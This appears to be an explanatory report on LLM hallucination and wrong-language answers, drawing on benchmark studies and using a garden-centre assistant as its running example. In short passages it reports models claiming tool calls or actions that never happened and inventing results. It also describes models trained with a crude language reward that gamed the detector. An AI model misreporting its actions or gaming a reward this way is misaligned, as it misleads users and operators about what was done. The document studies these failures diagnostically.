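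Sometimes the false assumption is about the assistant itself. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address. A tool is a function, such as an order lookup, that the software runs when the model requests it. The model had no tools, but it agreed to use this one and reported that the restaurant was at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When asked to look up reviews of a different restaurant with another missing tool, the same model replied that it had no access to such a tool and explained how to search by hand.

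Anthropic tests separately for factual errors and for accepting false premises, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

### Tool calls and actions that never happened

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format. The software recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the input, and the model then writes its reply. But the model can also write "I've cancelled your order" without making the request. To the customer, this looks the same as the message after a real cancellation. The operator can tell the difference by checking the software's log of tool calls, and can also have the software show its own confirmation so that the customer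 doesn't have to rely on the model's message.

Yin and colleagues measured how often models invent or misuse tools. They chose 296 tools, covering areas such as web search, transport and health care, and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. In one task, the user names a tool but the model has none, as in the Blue Elephant request. In the other, the user describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has only one tool, which is unsuitable, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

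Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers, counting one as a hallucination if the tested model claimed or used a missing tool, made up a tool of its own, or answered directly as though it had the information. The researchers checked some of the judgments by hand and agreed with the vast majority.

Models that reason before they answer hallucinated more often than their non-reasoning counterparts in every pair the researchers tested. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers for five of the pairs.

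| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, ordinary | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
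| Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The two Qwen3 rows are the cleanest comparison, because they use the same model with its reasoning switched on or off. Some of the differences between them are small, such as the rise from 4.1 to 5.4 percent, which is about four answers out of 296. Hallucination rates also vary widely between models. Kimi-K2, a very large model, hallucinated far less often with reasoning than the small Qwen2.5-7B did without it.

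All these models did worse with an irrelevant tool than with no tool, which is consistent with the idea that a wrong page can mislead a model more than a missing page. But the system prompts also differed. The prompt without a tool was only "You are a helpful assistant.", while the one with an irrelevant tool had long instructions for calling functions, which may have encouraged the model to call one.

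### Whether reasoning training causes the problem

To find out whether reasoning itself was responsible, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that require tools. They trained one to call the tools directly and the other to write out its reasoning first, keeping the data, reward and other settings the same. They then tried two remedies on the second copy. The last column of the table gives each version's score on a separate set of tool tasks, where higher is better.

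| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Tool-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The reasoning version with a guardrail instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The reasoning version after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

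The reasoning version hallucinated far more, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. But that version also learned much more from its training, as its tool-task score shows. A model that is good at using tools may be quicker to use them whether or not it reasons first, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. In another experiment, which supports their conclusion, the researchers trained the original model to reason through school mathematics problems without tools, and its tool hallucinations still rose steadily.

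A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase. After the tool training with reasoning, the model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, while its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. An operator who chose a model by these scores would have had little warning of the increase.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model, with less success. They compared its internal activity before and after the mathematics training on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool questions. This suggests the training had disturbed whatever the model used to handle tools. But after the tool training, activity on both kinds of question shifted by similar amounts, so training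 doesn't disturb only the subjects it leaves out. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal explanation.

Their guardrail was a line at the end of the system prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." It removed about eight hallucinated answers out of 296 in the first task and about three in the second. They conclude that the trained behaviour is too ingrained for a simple prompt to correct.

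That is a fair conclusion for this model, but the experiment was a hard test for any instruction. The researchers chose a model with a hallucination rate of 90 percent or more, and the instruction's wording fitted only one of the two tasks. In the second task, the operator had provided the calculator, so a model that used it for a weather question didn't violate the instruction. The instruction also left out what to do without the right tool. An instruction such as "if no tool fits the request, say so" would have covered both tasks, though we can't tell from this study whether it would have worked.

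Preference training worked better. The researchers trained the model to favour the better answer in each pair, which meant acknowledging when the tool was missing and using it when it was available, so that the model would not learn simply to refuse. Hallucinations fell by 34 percentage points in the first task and 29 in the second, but the tool-task score dropped from 0.45 to 0.34, losing almost half of the gain from the earlier training.

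### Conversations that build on an early invention

A false statement in the assistant's first reply becomes part of the input for its second. Suppose the assistant invents a 20 percent spring discount. The customer asks what a £40 rose bush would cost with the discount, and the assistant answers £32. The arithmetic is correct, so a check of that reply alone would find no error. By the third message the customer is referring to "your discount", so the customer's messages now support the false claim too.

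The same thing can happen within a single reply. In the Blue Elephant answer, the model wrote that it would use the tool, and then that it had used it. An address was the natural thing to write next, and an admission that no tool existed would have contradicted those two sentences.

In a long conversation, the software can also trim the retrieved page with the real prices but keep a recent message that repeats the false discount, leaving nothing to correct the error. Starting a new conversation removes the false discount from the input, unless the product carries notes over between conversations. Yin and colleagues tested only single requests and note that errors may compound when an assistant uses several tools in a row.

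### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Newer models mostly hallucinate less than the ones they replace, according to their developers' own tests. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. A current model has no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on what the testers count and how they run the model. Three sets of figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, published when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, show how much these choices can change the rate.

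| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Rate without web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The first two columns come from AIGazine, which describes a test on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that could search the web. One column counts individual claims and the other counts whole replies, which usually contain several claims. If each claim independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, a reply with seven claims has a 5.5 percent chance of containing at least one error.

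The last column comes from a blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which adds that the model's rate falls when it can browse the web. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in the first two columns and clearly better in the third. The first two columns could mislead an operator whose assistant has no web search, and the third could mislead one whose assistant has it.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini their short factual questions without telling it to guess, it answered 21 percent of all the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up 57 percent of the questions it chose to answer and 25 percent of those it did not answer correctly, including abstentions. A developer could accurately report any of these figures as the model's hallucination rate.

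Published scores may also come from settings that a shop would never use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found a disclaimer in the announcement: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Effort is how much the model reasons before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests, which include an internal hallucination benchmark.

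The difference between settings can be large. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 for general ability, but the model takes nearly four minutes to start answering at the setting tested. A garden centre would surely choose a faster setting for live chat, and Yin and colleagues' results with Qwen3 suggest that hallucination rates can change with the amount of reasoning.

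Tests built from short factual questions can also miss subtler errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In trials on demanding scientific tasks, Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature but prone to "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". The model may well cite real papers and describe them accurately, so a check for invented references would pass the answer even if the papers don't support its claims.

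## Why assistants answer in the wrong language

A model determines the language of its answer one token at a time, as it does the rest of the answer. It can therefore start in the wrong language, switch partway through, or use another language for a single word and then switch back. Different causes tend to produce different kinds of error.

### From a whole answer to part of a word

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) sorts these errors by how much of the answer is in the wrong language. If a customer asks the garden centre's assistant in Arabic how to prune a rose, an answer entirely in English is full-response confusion. An answer with some lines in Arabic and others in English is line-level confusion, and a stray English word or phrase in an Arabic sentence is word-level confusion.

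An error can also be as small as a single word or sentence. In an example from *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), the open model OLMo 3.1 was answering in Korean about liberation days when it wrote "colonialism" mostly in Cyrillic letters, with a Korean syllable in the middle. Another open model, Qwen 2.5, explained the past tense in Korean but wrote most of the last sentence in Chinese.

An answer in the same language as the question is still a wrong-language answer if the user asked for a different language. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 a question in French and instructed it to answer in German, but it answered in French.

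### Foreign words that belong in the answer

Some answers need more than one language. An Arabic answer about roses may well include the Latin name *Rosa canina*, which a customer would want to see. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases. Names such as Python and iPhone usually stay in Latin letters. Program code uses English keywords even when the user asks for it in Chinese. Someone learning French needs to see the French phrase that the answer explains.

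People naturally alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching. An operator therefore can't fix wrong-language answers by blocking every foreign character, and a test that counts every foreign character as an error will report too many failures.

Poor style is also a separate problem, because the answer is still in the language the user expected. Oh and colleagues found Korean answers full of word-for-word translations from English where a Korean speaker would use a loanword, or the reverse.

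### Messages written in two languages

When customers change language between messages, the operator can have the assistant answer in the language of the latest message (query-following) or stay in the language of the conversation so far (context-anchoring). Query-following doesn't clearly specify which language to use when a single message contains two.

OLA is a test made of such messages in Korean and English. Oh and colleagues first examined 335 real conversations that mixed the two languages and found that users stated which language they wanted in only 45 of them, so the assistant had to infer it in the other 290.

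In the simple part of the test, the languages are mixed within a sentence, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set". The grammar is English, so English is the matrix language and the answer should be in English. In the complex part, the instruction is in one language and the text it concerns is in the other. If a user pastes in an English article and asks in Korean about its predictions, the answer should be in Korean. If the user asks in Korean for a more detailed version of the article, the new version should be in English.

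To check these expectations, the researchers recruited three native speakers of English and three of Korean, all with at least a basic command of the other language. The annotators imagined that they had written each message, chose the language they would expect in reply, and rated how much a reply in the other language would bother them. They would reject a "critical" reply and ask again, accept an "uncomfortable" one but specify the language in future, and not mind a "trivial" one. For over 92 percent of the simple messages, they rated a reply in the other language uncomfortable or critical.

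The researchers kept a message only if at least two annotators agreed on the expected language. They also turned requests such as "write an essay" into questions, because annotators had disagreed about the expected language depending on whether "essay" was in English or Korean. The final test therefore excludes most messages that could reasonably be answered in either language, so a low score is hard to attribute to ambiguous messages.

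An answer passes if most of its sentences are in the expected language, so a stray word doesn't make it fail. The table gives pass rates for the simple part, including Chinese and Indonesian versions for which the researchers did not survey annotators.

| Message | Expected answer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with Korean phrases | English | 20.2% | 21.5% | 71.7% |
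| Korean with English phrases | Korean | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| English with Chinese phrases | English | 36.5% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Chinese with English phrases | Chinese | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| English with Indonesian phrases | English | 41.6% | 16.9% | 44.4% |
| Indonesian with English phrases | Indonesian | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.9% |

(Another table in the paper puts the first two figures for English with Korean phrases slightly higher, at 21.7 and 24.4 percent.)

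A few foreign words in a message were usually enough to make Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both released in late 2025, stop answering in English. Qwen 2.5, an older and smaller model, did better on most of these messages. On the complex part of the test by Oh and colleagues, the five models passed 57.9 to 68.0 percent of the time. When the message named the language to use, all five answered in it almost every time. The models can write both languages, and their errors come from choosing the wrong one.

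The choice of answer language seems to depend on superficial features of the message. A Korean answer became more likely as the share of Korean letters increased. The last word also mattered, whatever its role in the sentence, while the first word had no comparable effect. Telling the models to decide on a language before answering did not reliably help and often made things worse. On average, over 92 percent of the answers were in the language the model had chosen in its reasoning, so most of the errors were already present in that choice.

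GPT-4o wrote the mixed messages by swapping phrases between translations, and real customers may mix languages differently. The annotators objected to Korean answers even though they, like anyone who drops Korean phrases into English, could probably read them.

### Counting wrong lines and wrong words

Marchisio and colleagues published the first standard test for this failure, the Language Confusion Benchmark, in 2024. It covers 15 languages, with 2,600 prompts that call for an answer in the same language and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

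The benchmark has two main measures. Let $R$ be the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the answers with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) looks only at answers that passed the line test, and gives the share of these with no wrong word:

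$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

Suppose the garden centre's assistant writes 100 answers to Arabic questions. Twenty of them contain a line of English, and four of the other eighty contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80 percent, and the word-level rate is 76 out of 80, or 95 percent. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, stays close to the lower one when they are far apart:

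$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 + 0.95} \approx 87\%$$

The word-level rate can be misleading on its own. If 99 of 100 answers were entirely in English and one was in faultless Arabic, the word-level rate would be 100 percent, while the combined score would be 2 percent.

The benchmark uses a small program called fastText to identify the language of each line longer than four words, because fastText is unreliable on very short text. It uses cruder rules to check single words. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Arabic or Korean, it looks for words from an English dictionary and ignores capitalised ones, which are often names. In languages with a Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it doesn't detect a Spanish word in a French answer.

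The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 70B passed the line test on only 46.0 percent of prompts that called for an answer in the prompt's own language, while GPT-4o passed on 98.9 percent. Llama 3.1, released the same year, reached 99.0 percent. Prompts that asked for an answer in a different language were harder, and GPT-4o passed on 92.4 percent of them.

Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), but its weaknesses have become clearer. Zhang and colleagues chose other tests because some of the benchmark's prompts call for natural code-switching and its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. *TLPO* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce language confusion. It reports results under two rules, one that treats English words as neutral and a stricter one that counts them all as errors. *Language-Aware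 Token Boosting* (2026) measures confusion separately for tokens, lines and whole answers.

Coarser measures miss more language errors. Some studies run a detector over the whole text and record only its main language. *AdaMame* (2026) shows that reasoning can get a perfect score this way despite a good deal of language mixing, which line and word rates detect. A published error rate therefore means little unless it states whether the testers counted errors by whole text, line or word.

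### Post-training that favours one language

Part of the improvement since 2024 probably comes from the languages that developers use in post-training. Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on prompts in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The base version of Llama 2 70B continued the text in the right language on 98.5 percent of prompts. After Meta's post-training, the model used the right language on only 6.0 percent and answered almost everything in English.

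To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned one base model, Command R, on different sets of examples. Its line-level pass rate was 86.2 percent before fine-tuning. Training on English examples lowered the rate to 77.8 percent, while training on a mixture with only a tenth of the examples in languages other than English raised it to 98.3 percent. So a developer can prevent most whole-line errors with a fairly small amount of multilingual data.

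The same training did not help with stray words. The word-level pass rate fell from 98.7 percent to 95.5 after the multilingual examples, and to 93.4 after further training on preferred answers. OLA shows a similar problem in newer models. Oh and colleagues sent mixed-language messages with Korean grammar and counted answers containing characters from scripts that neither language uses, such as Cyrillic, Thai or Japanese.

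| Stage of training | OLMo 3 family | Qwen 2.5 family |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| After training on examples and preferences | 7.77% | 2.00% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 10.25% | 9.42% |

Russian letters were the most common stray characters in both model families after post-training. The comparison shows at which stage stray characters appear, but not why.

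Post-training can also make models too likely to answer in a language other than English. In both model families, training on examples and preferences made models more likely to answer OLA's mixed messages in Korean, including when the user expected English. Oh and colleagues suspect that the training data mostly pairs mixed-language messages with non-English answers. Alternatively, developers may have responded to complaints about English answers by training their models to follow any sign of another language. Either explanation would fit the results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but outsiders can't inspect the data.

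Training a model to choose the expected language helps somewhat. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 on only 1,079 pairs of answers to messages that mix languages, teaching it to prefer the answer in the expected language. On English sentences with Korean phrases, its pass rate rose from 57.4 to 66.3 percent. With Chinese phrases, which the training did not include, it rose from 32.5 to 49.1 percent. In the complex part of the test, the model gained six points in one direction and lost four in the other.

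### When a foreign word gets the highest score

A model can start an answer in the right language and then switch to another partway through. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, studied these switches and traced some of them to how a model calculates each token's score, or logit.

The weights contain a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, called its output embedding, $e_i$. At each step the model condenses the text so far into another list of the same length, the hidden state $h$. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which we can write in terms of their lengths and the angle between them:

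$$\text{logit}_i = h \cdot e_i = \|h\| \, \|e_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

The cosine measures how well a token fits the text so far. The norm $\|h\|$ is the same for every token at a given step, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But $\|e_i\|$, the norm of the token's embedding, differs between tokens, so a token with a large norm can rank above one that fits better.

In an example with invented numbers, an answer in Hebrew has only two candidates for the next token, the Hebrew and Chinese words for "soil". $\|h\|$ is 10.

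| Candidate | Norm | Cosine | Score | Probability | Score divided by norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew word | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 39% | 5.00 | 69% |
| Chinese word | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.46 | 61% | 4.20 | 31% |

The Hebrew word fits better, but the Chinese word scores higher because its norm is larger. Dividing each score by the token's norm gives the Hebrew word the higher score.

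Real models show this kind of imbalance. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 5 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model. If norms were unrelated to language, about 5 percent of the tokens in any script would be among them. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 10.7 percent for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6 percent for Latin tokens and 0.14 percent for the remaining scripts combined, such as Hebrew and Thai. Tokens from scripts with more training text tend to have larger norms.

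The researchers acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation. English and Chinese tokens both have large norms, so the imbalance doesn't account for confusion between those two languages. It also doesn't easily explain the results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. None of that model's largest-norm tokens are Chinese or Japanese, yet such characters appeared in 0.38 percent of its answers to coding problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

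The researchers also examined how Qwen3-8B ranked candidate tokens at steps where the pool included a token in a different language from the previous token. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74 percent of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29 percent of the time.

Lowering the temperature therefore helps little. Always picking the most likely token reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues saw a larger benefit with Command R, whose word-level pass rate fell from 97.2 to 86.5 percent when the temperature was raised from 0 to 1. In a small sample of its Chinese answers, English words appeared mostly where the model spread probability over several tokens, as with "neuf" in the opening-hours example.

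### How often commercial models slip

Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial models on translation from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They chose sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters and counted every answer with at least one unwanted character.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
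| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The Latin column probably overstates the problem a little, because a translator may reasonably leave a name in Latin letters even if the reference translation doesn't. Chinese characters in a Hebrew sentence are harder to justify. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The rates are for single-sentence translations, so a long chat answer has more chances to contain an error.

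The half-percent error rate in translation is far lower than the rate on OLA, where GPT-5.1 chose the wrong language for most English sentences with Korean phrases. The two tests measure different kinds of error. A translation request names the language, so any error happens while the model is writing, whereas OLA leaves the language unstated, so the model can choose the wrong one before it starts.

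### A filter on the candidate tokens

A token in the right language nearly always ranks near the top, so Zhang and colleagues built a filter that removes the wrong ones. Their Language Confusion Gate is a small network that uses the model's hidden state to predict which kinds of script may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. Among the tokens that the sampling settings allow, the software blocks any in a script the gate has excluded before the next token is drawn. The model's weights don't change.

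The researchers trained the gate on the model's own candidates, after dividing each score by the token's norm. As a precaution, the gate never blocks symbols or the less common scripts, and it always permits the script of the previous word. It also does not intervene when none of the model's leading candidates are in the scripts it expects.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, before and after | Latin, before and after |
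|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

Translation quality did not fall. A gate trained without the norm correction left Latin letters in 5.7 percent of Llama's translations, compared with 2.9 percent with it, which is further evidence that large norms cause some of the errors.

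The gate also blocks some words that belong in the answer. It would have allowed 86.7 percent of the English words that human judges had approved in Qwen3-8B's translations. For sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations that also contained them fell from 46 to 26 percent with the gate. The references were only a sample of acceptable translations, so it is hard to say how many of the lost words mattered.

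The gate also cannot separate languages that share a script, so it lets an English word into a Spanish answer. It would also let a Thai word into an English answer, because it never blocks the group that contains Thai. A garden centre that rents its model cannot install a gate, because the gate needs access to the model's hidden state and control over its scores. The model's developer could install one, and Zhang and colleagues note that some of the commercial models may already use something similar.

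### Retrieved pages in another language

Retrieval often brings a second language into the input. A customer may write to the garden centre in Polish, but all the shop's pages are in English. Li, Xu and Xie (2025) measured how much this affects the language of the answer in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They translated three sets of questions, with their supporting passages, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, the instructions and the worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the passages.

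Answers to Chinese questions were in Chinese 92.0 percent of the time when the passages were in Chinese, but only 68.4 percent of the time when the passages were in English, even though the prompt told the model to answer in Chinese. English passages caused the most disruption for questions in other languages, and English questions were the least affected by passages in another language.

When models were given a Chinese question with Arabic or Russian passages and answered in the wrong language, they usually answered in English rather than in the language of the passages. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large share of English in pretraining. The models often began reasoning in the right language and switched partway through.

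Many of the answers were still correct. When GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the reference answers, 42 to 63 percent matched in meaning, depending on the model and the languages. Scores based on shared words rose when the researchers translated the wrong-language answers back. Most of the language mismatches they classified were in how the model wrote a name. A Chinese customer who gets an English name for a rose may not consider that a failure, so the drop from 92.0 to 68.4 percent probably exaggerates the harm.

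Li and colleagues tested only LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. The Language Confusion Benchmark had shown that the larger version of Llama 3 often answered in English even without retrieved text, so these results may reflect Llama 3's post-training as much as the retrieved passages. Oh and colleagues found the opposite tendency in newer models, though in their test the second language was in the user's own message. Operators can't assume that a current model will wrongly favour English too, and would do better to test it on their own pages.

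A single irrelevant sentence in another language can make a model switch languages. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) began each of 500 English trivia questions with a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore that sentence as unrelated to the question. Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi script in 58.2 percent of its answers. Four other small models did so in at most 1.2 percent, including Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta also built to support Hindi. So a model's ability to write a language does not by itself make it switch.

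The experiment also shows how a wrong-language answer can pass for a hallucination. The grader compared each answer with a list of accepted English answers, so "Colombia" in Hindi script counted as wrong. The share of Llama's answers marked false rose from 41.6 to 71.0 percent. The researchers then read the 148 switched answers to questions that the model had got right without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were still correct. Counting those as right lowered the rate to 47.0 percent. An operator who saw only the 71.0 percent figure might look for missing facts when the model had mostly changed its script.

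### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to mix languages if the reward does not depend on which language it uses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

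For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}$$

For example, suppose a model solves 70 percent of problems when it mixes languages and 60 percent when it reasons only in Korean, and a right answer earns 1 point. If only the answer counts, mixing earns 0.7 points on average and Korean earns 0.6, so training favours mixing. If the language reward is added and 60 percent of the words in the mixed reasoning are Korean, mixing earns 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 points and Korean earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. Training then favours Korean, even though the model solves fewer problems that way.

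The language reward seems to have reduced performance only slightly. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read.

A cruder reward can make language mixing worse. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method with one reward for the quality of the reasoning and another for its language, based on a detector's yes-or-no output. The resulting models reasoned largely in English and Chinese, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. *AdaMame* reports a similar result for a small model, which mixed languages in 56.7 percent of its reasoning before training and 82.0 percent after two rounds of M-Thinker. DeepSeek's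 reward is harder to satisfy this way because every foreign word lowers it.

Users often don't see the reasoning, so its language matters to them only if it affects the answer. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, measured the language of the reasoning separately from the answer. They gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages, at four levels of difficulty, and told the models to think and answer in the language of the problem.

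Several small reasoning models followed the instruction to answer in a given language on easy problems, but abruptly stopped doing so on harder ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 85.3 percent of its answers in Swahili on the easiest Swahili problems, but only 1.6 percent at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 percent, although the problems were harder. On Bengali problems, the share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1 to 0.5 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. The two levels contain different problems, so the comparison can't prove that changing language helped, but it is hard to see why else accuracy would rise.

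A model can reason in another language and still answer in the user's. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a larger model, never reasoned in Arabic when given Arabic problems, but at least 90 percent of its answers were in the right language in each of the eight languages, even at the highest difficulty. The three models without reasoning training also reached that level, with one exception. When the researchers stopped asking two of the small reasoning models to reason in the user's language and asked only that they answer in it, the share of answers in the right language was still below 90 percent for most languages on the hardest problems.

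These tests use olympiad problems, so they are weak evidence of how an assistant will answer a garden centre customer's question about compost. But a model can also leave a short answer to an easy question untranslated. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) found that Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes worked out the right answer in English and then answered "green" to a question in German, when the correct answer was "grün".

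### A fault in the servers

On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips, which put Thai and Chinese characters into some of Claude's answers. A change meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The fault was unrelated to the model's training or its input. A user who asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. The fault also produced obvious syntax errors in code.

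The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. An operator with access to both routes could have quickly told a server fault from a model fault by sending the same input through each.

Anthropic runs standard tests before a release and tries changes on a small group of servers first, but these checks did not catch the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An answer with one Thai word in it may still solve the problem and so pass a test that grades only the solution.

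Two other faults were active in the same weeks. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most probable token. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples.

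Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. An operator can run a similar check on its own assistant's answers. If the garden centre serves customers only in English and Polish, a few lines of code can flag any answer that contains Thai or Chinese characters. The check would miss an English answer to a Polish question. Catching that error requires a language detector and a record of the customer's message.

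## How failures are classified and rated by severity

The Thai characters in Claude's English answers were a language failure caused by a server fault, and they probably delayed most users only briefly. Another fault could produce the same symptom and do more harm, so an operator that logs failures needs to record separately what was wrong with the answer, which layer caused it, and whom it harmed and how.

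### Symptom, cause and harm

The garden centre's record might look like this:

| Failure | Symptom | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refund trees that die within a year" | Hallucination | Retrieval found no page on dead trees | A customer loses the price of a tree, or the shop pays for it |
| Last year's Sunday hours | Outdated answer | Nobody updated the web page | A customer makes a wasted trip |
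| English answer to a Polish question | Wrong-language response | A habit from post-training | A customer can't read the answer |

The symptom comes first because the operator can record it on the day of the complaint, while the cause may take weeks to find. Published classifications sometimes mix these columns. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists the kinds of hallucination separately from their causes in the data, the model and the prompt, but it puts adversarial attacks, in which someone words a message to trick the model, in both lists. It also lists defamation, which is a harm, as a kind of hallucination.

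*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's common form for reporting AI incidents. The form has 29 fields, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory, including the severity, the type of harm and whether the AI system directly caused the incident or only contributed to it. Optional fields cover the number of people affected and faults in the training data and the model. No field covers retrieval or the system prompt, so a shop that typed the wrong opening hours into its system prompt would have to explain this in free text.

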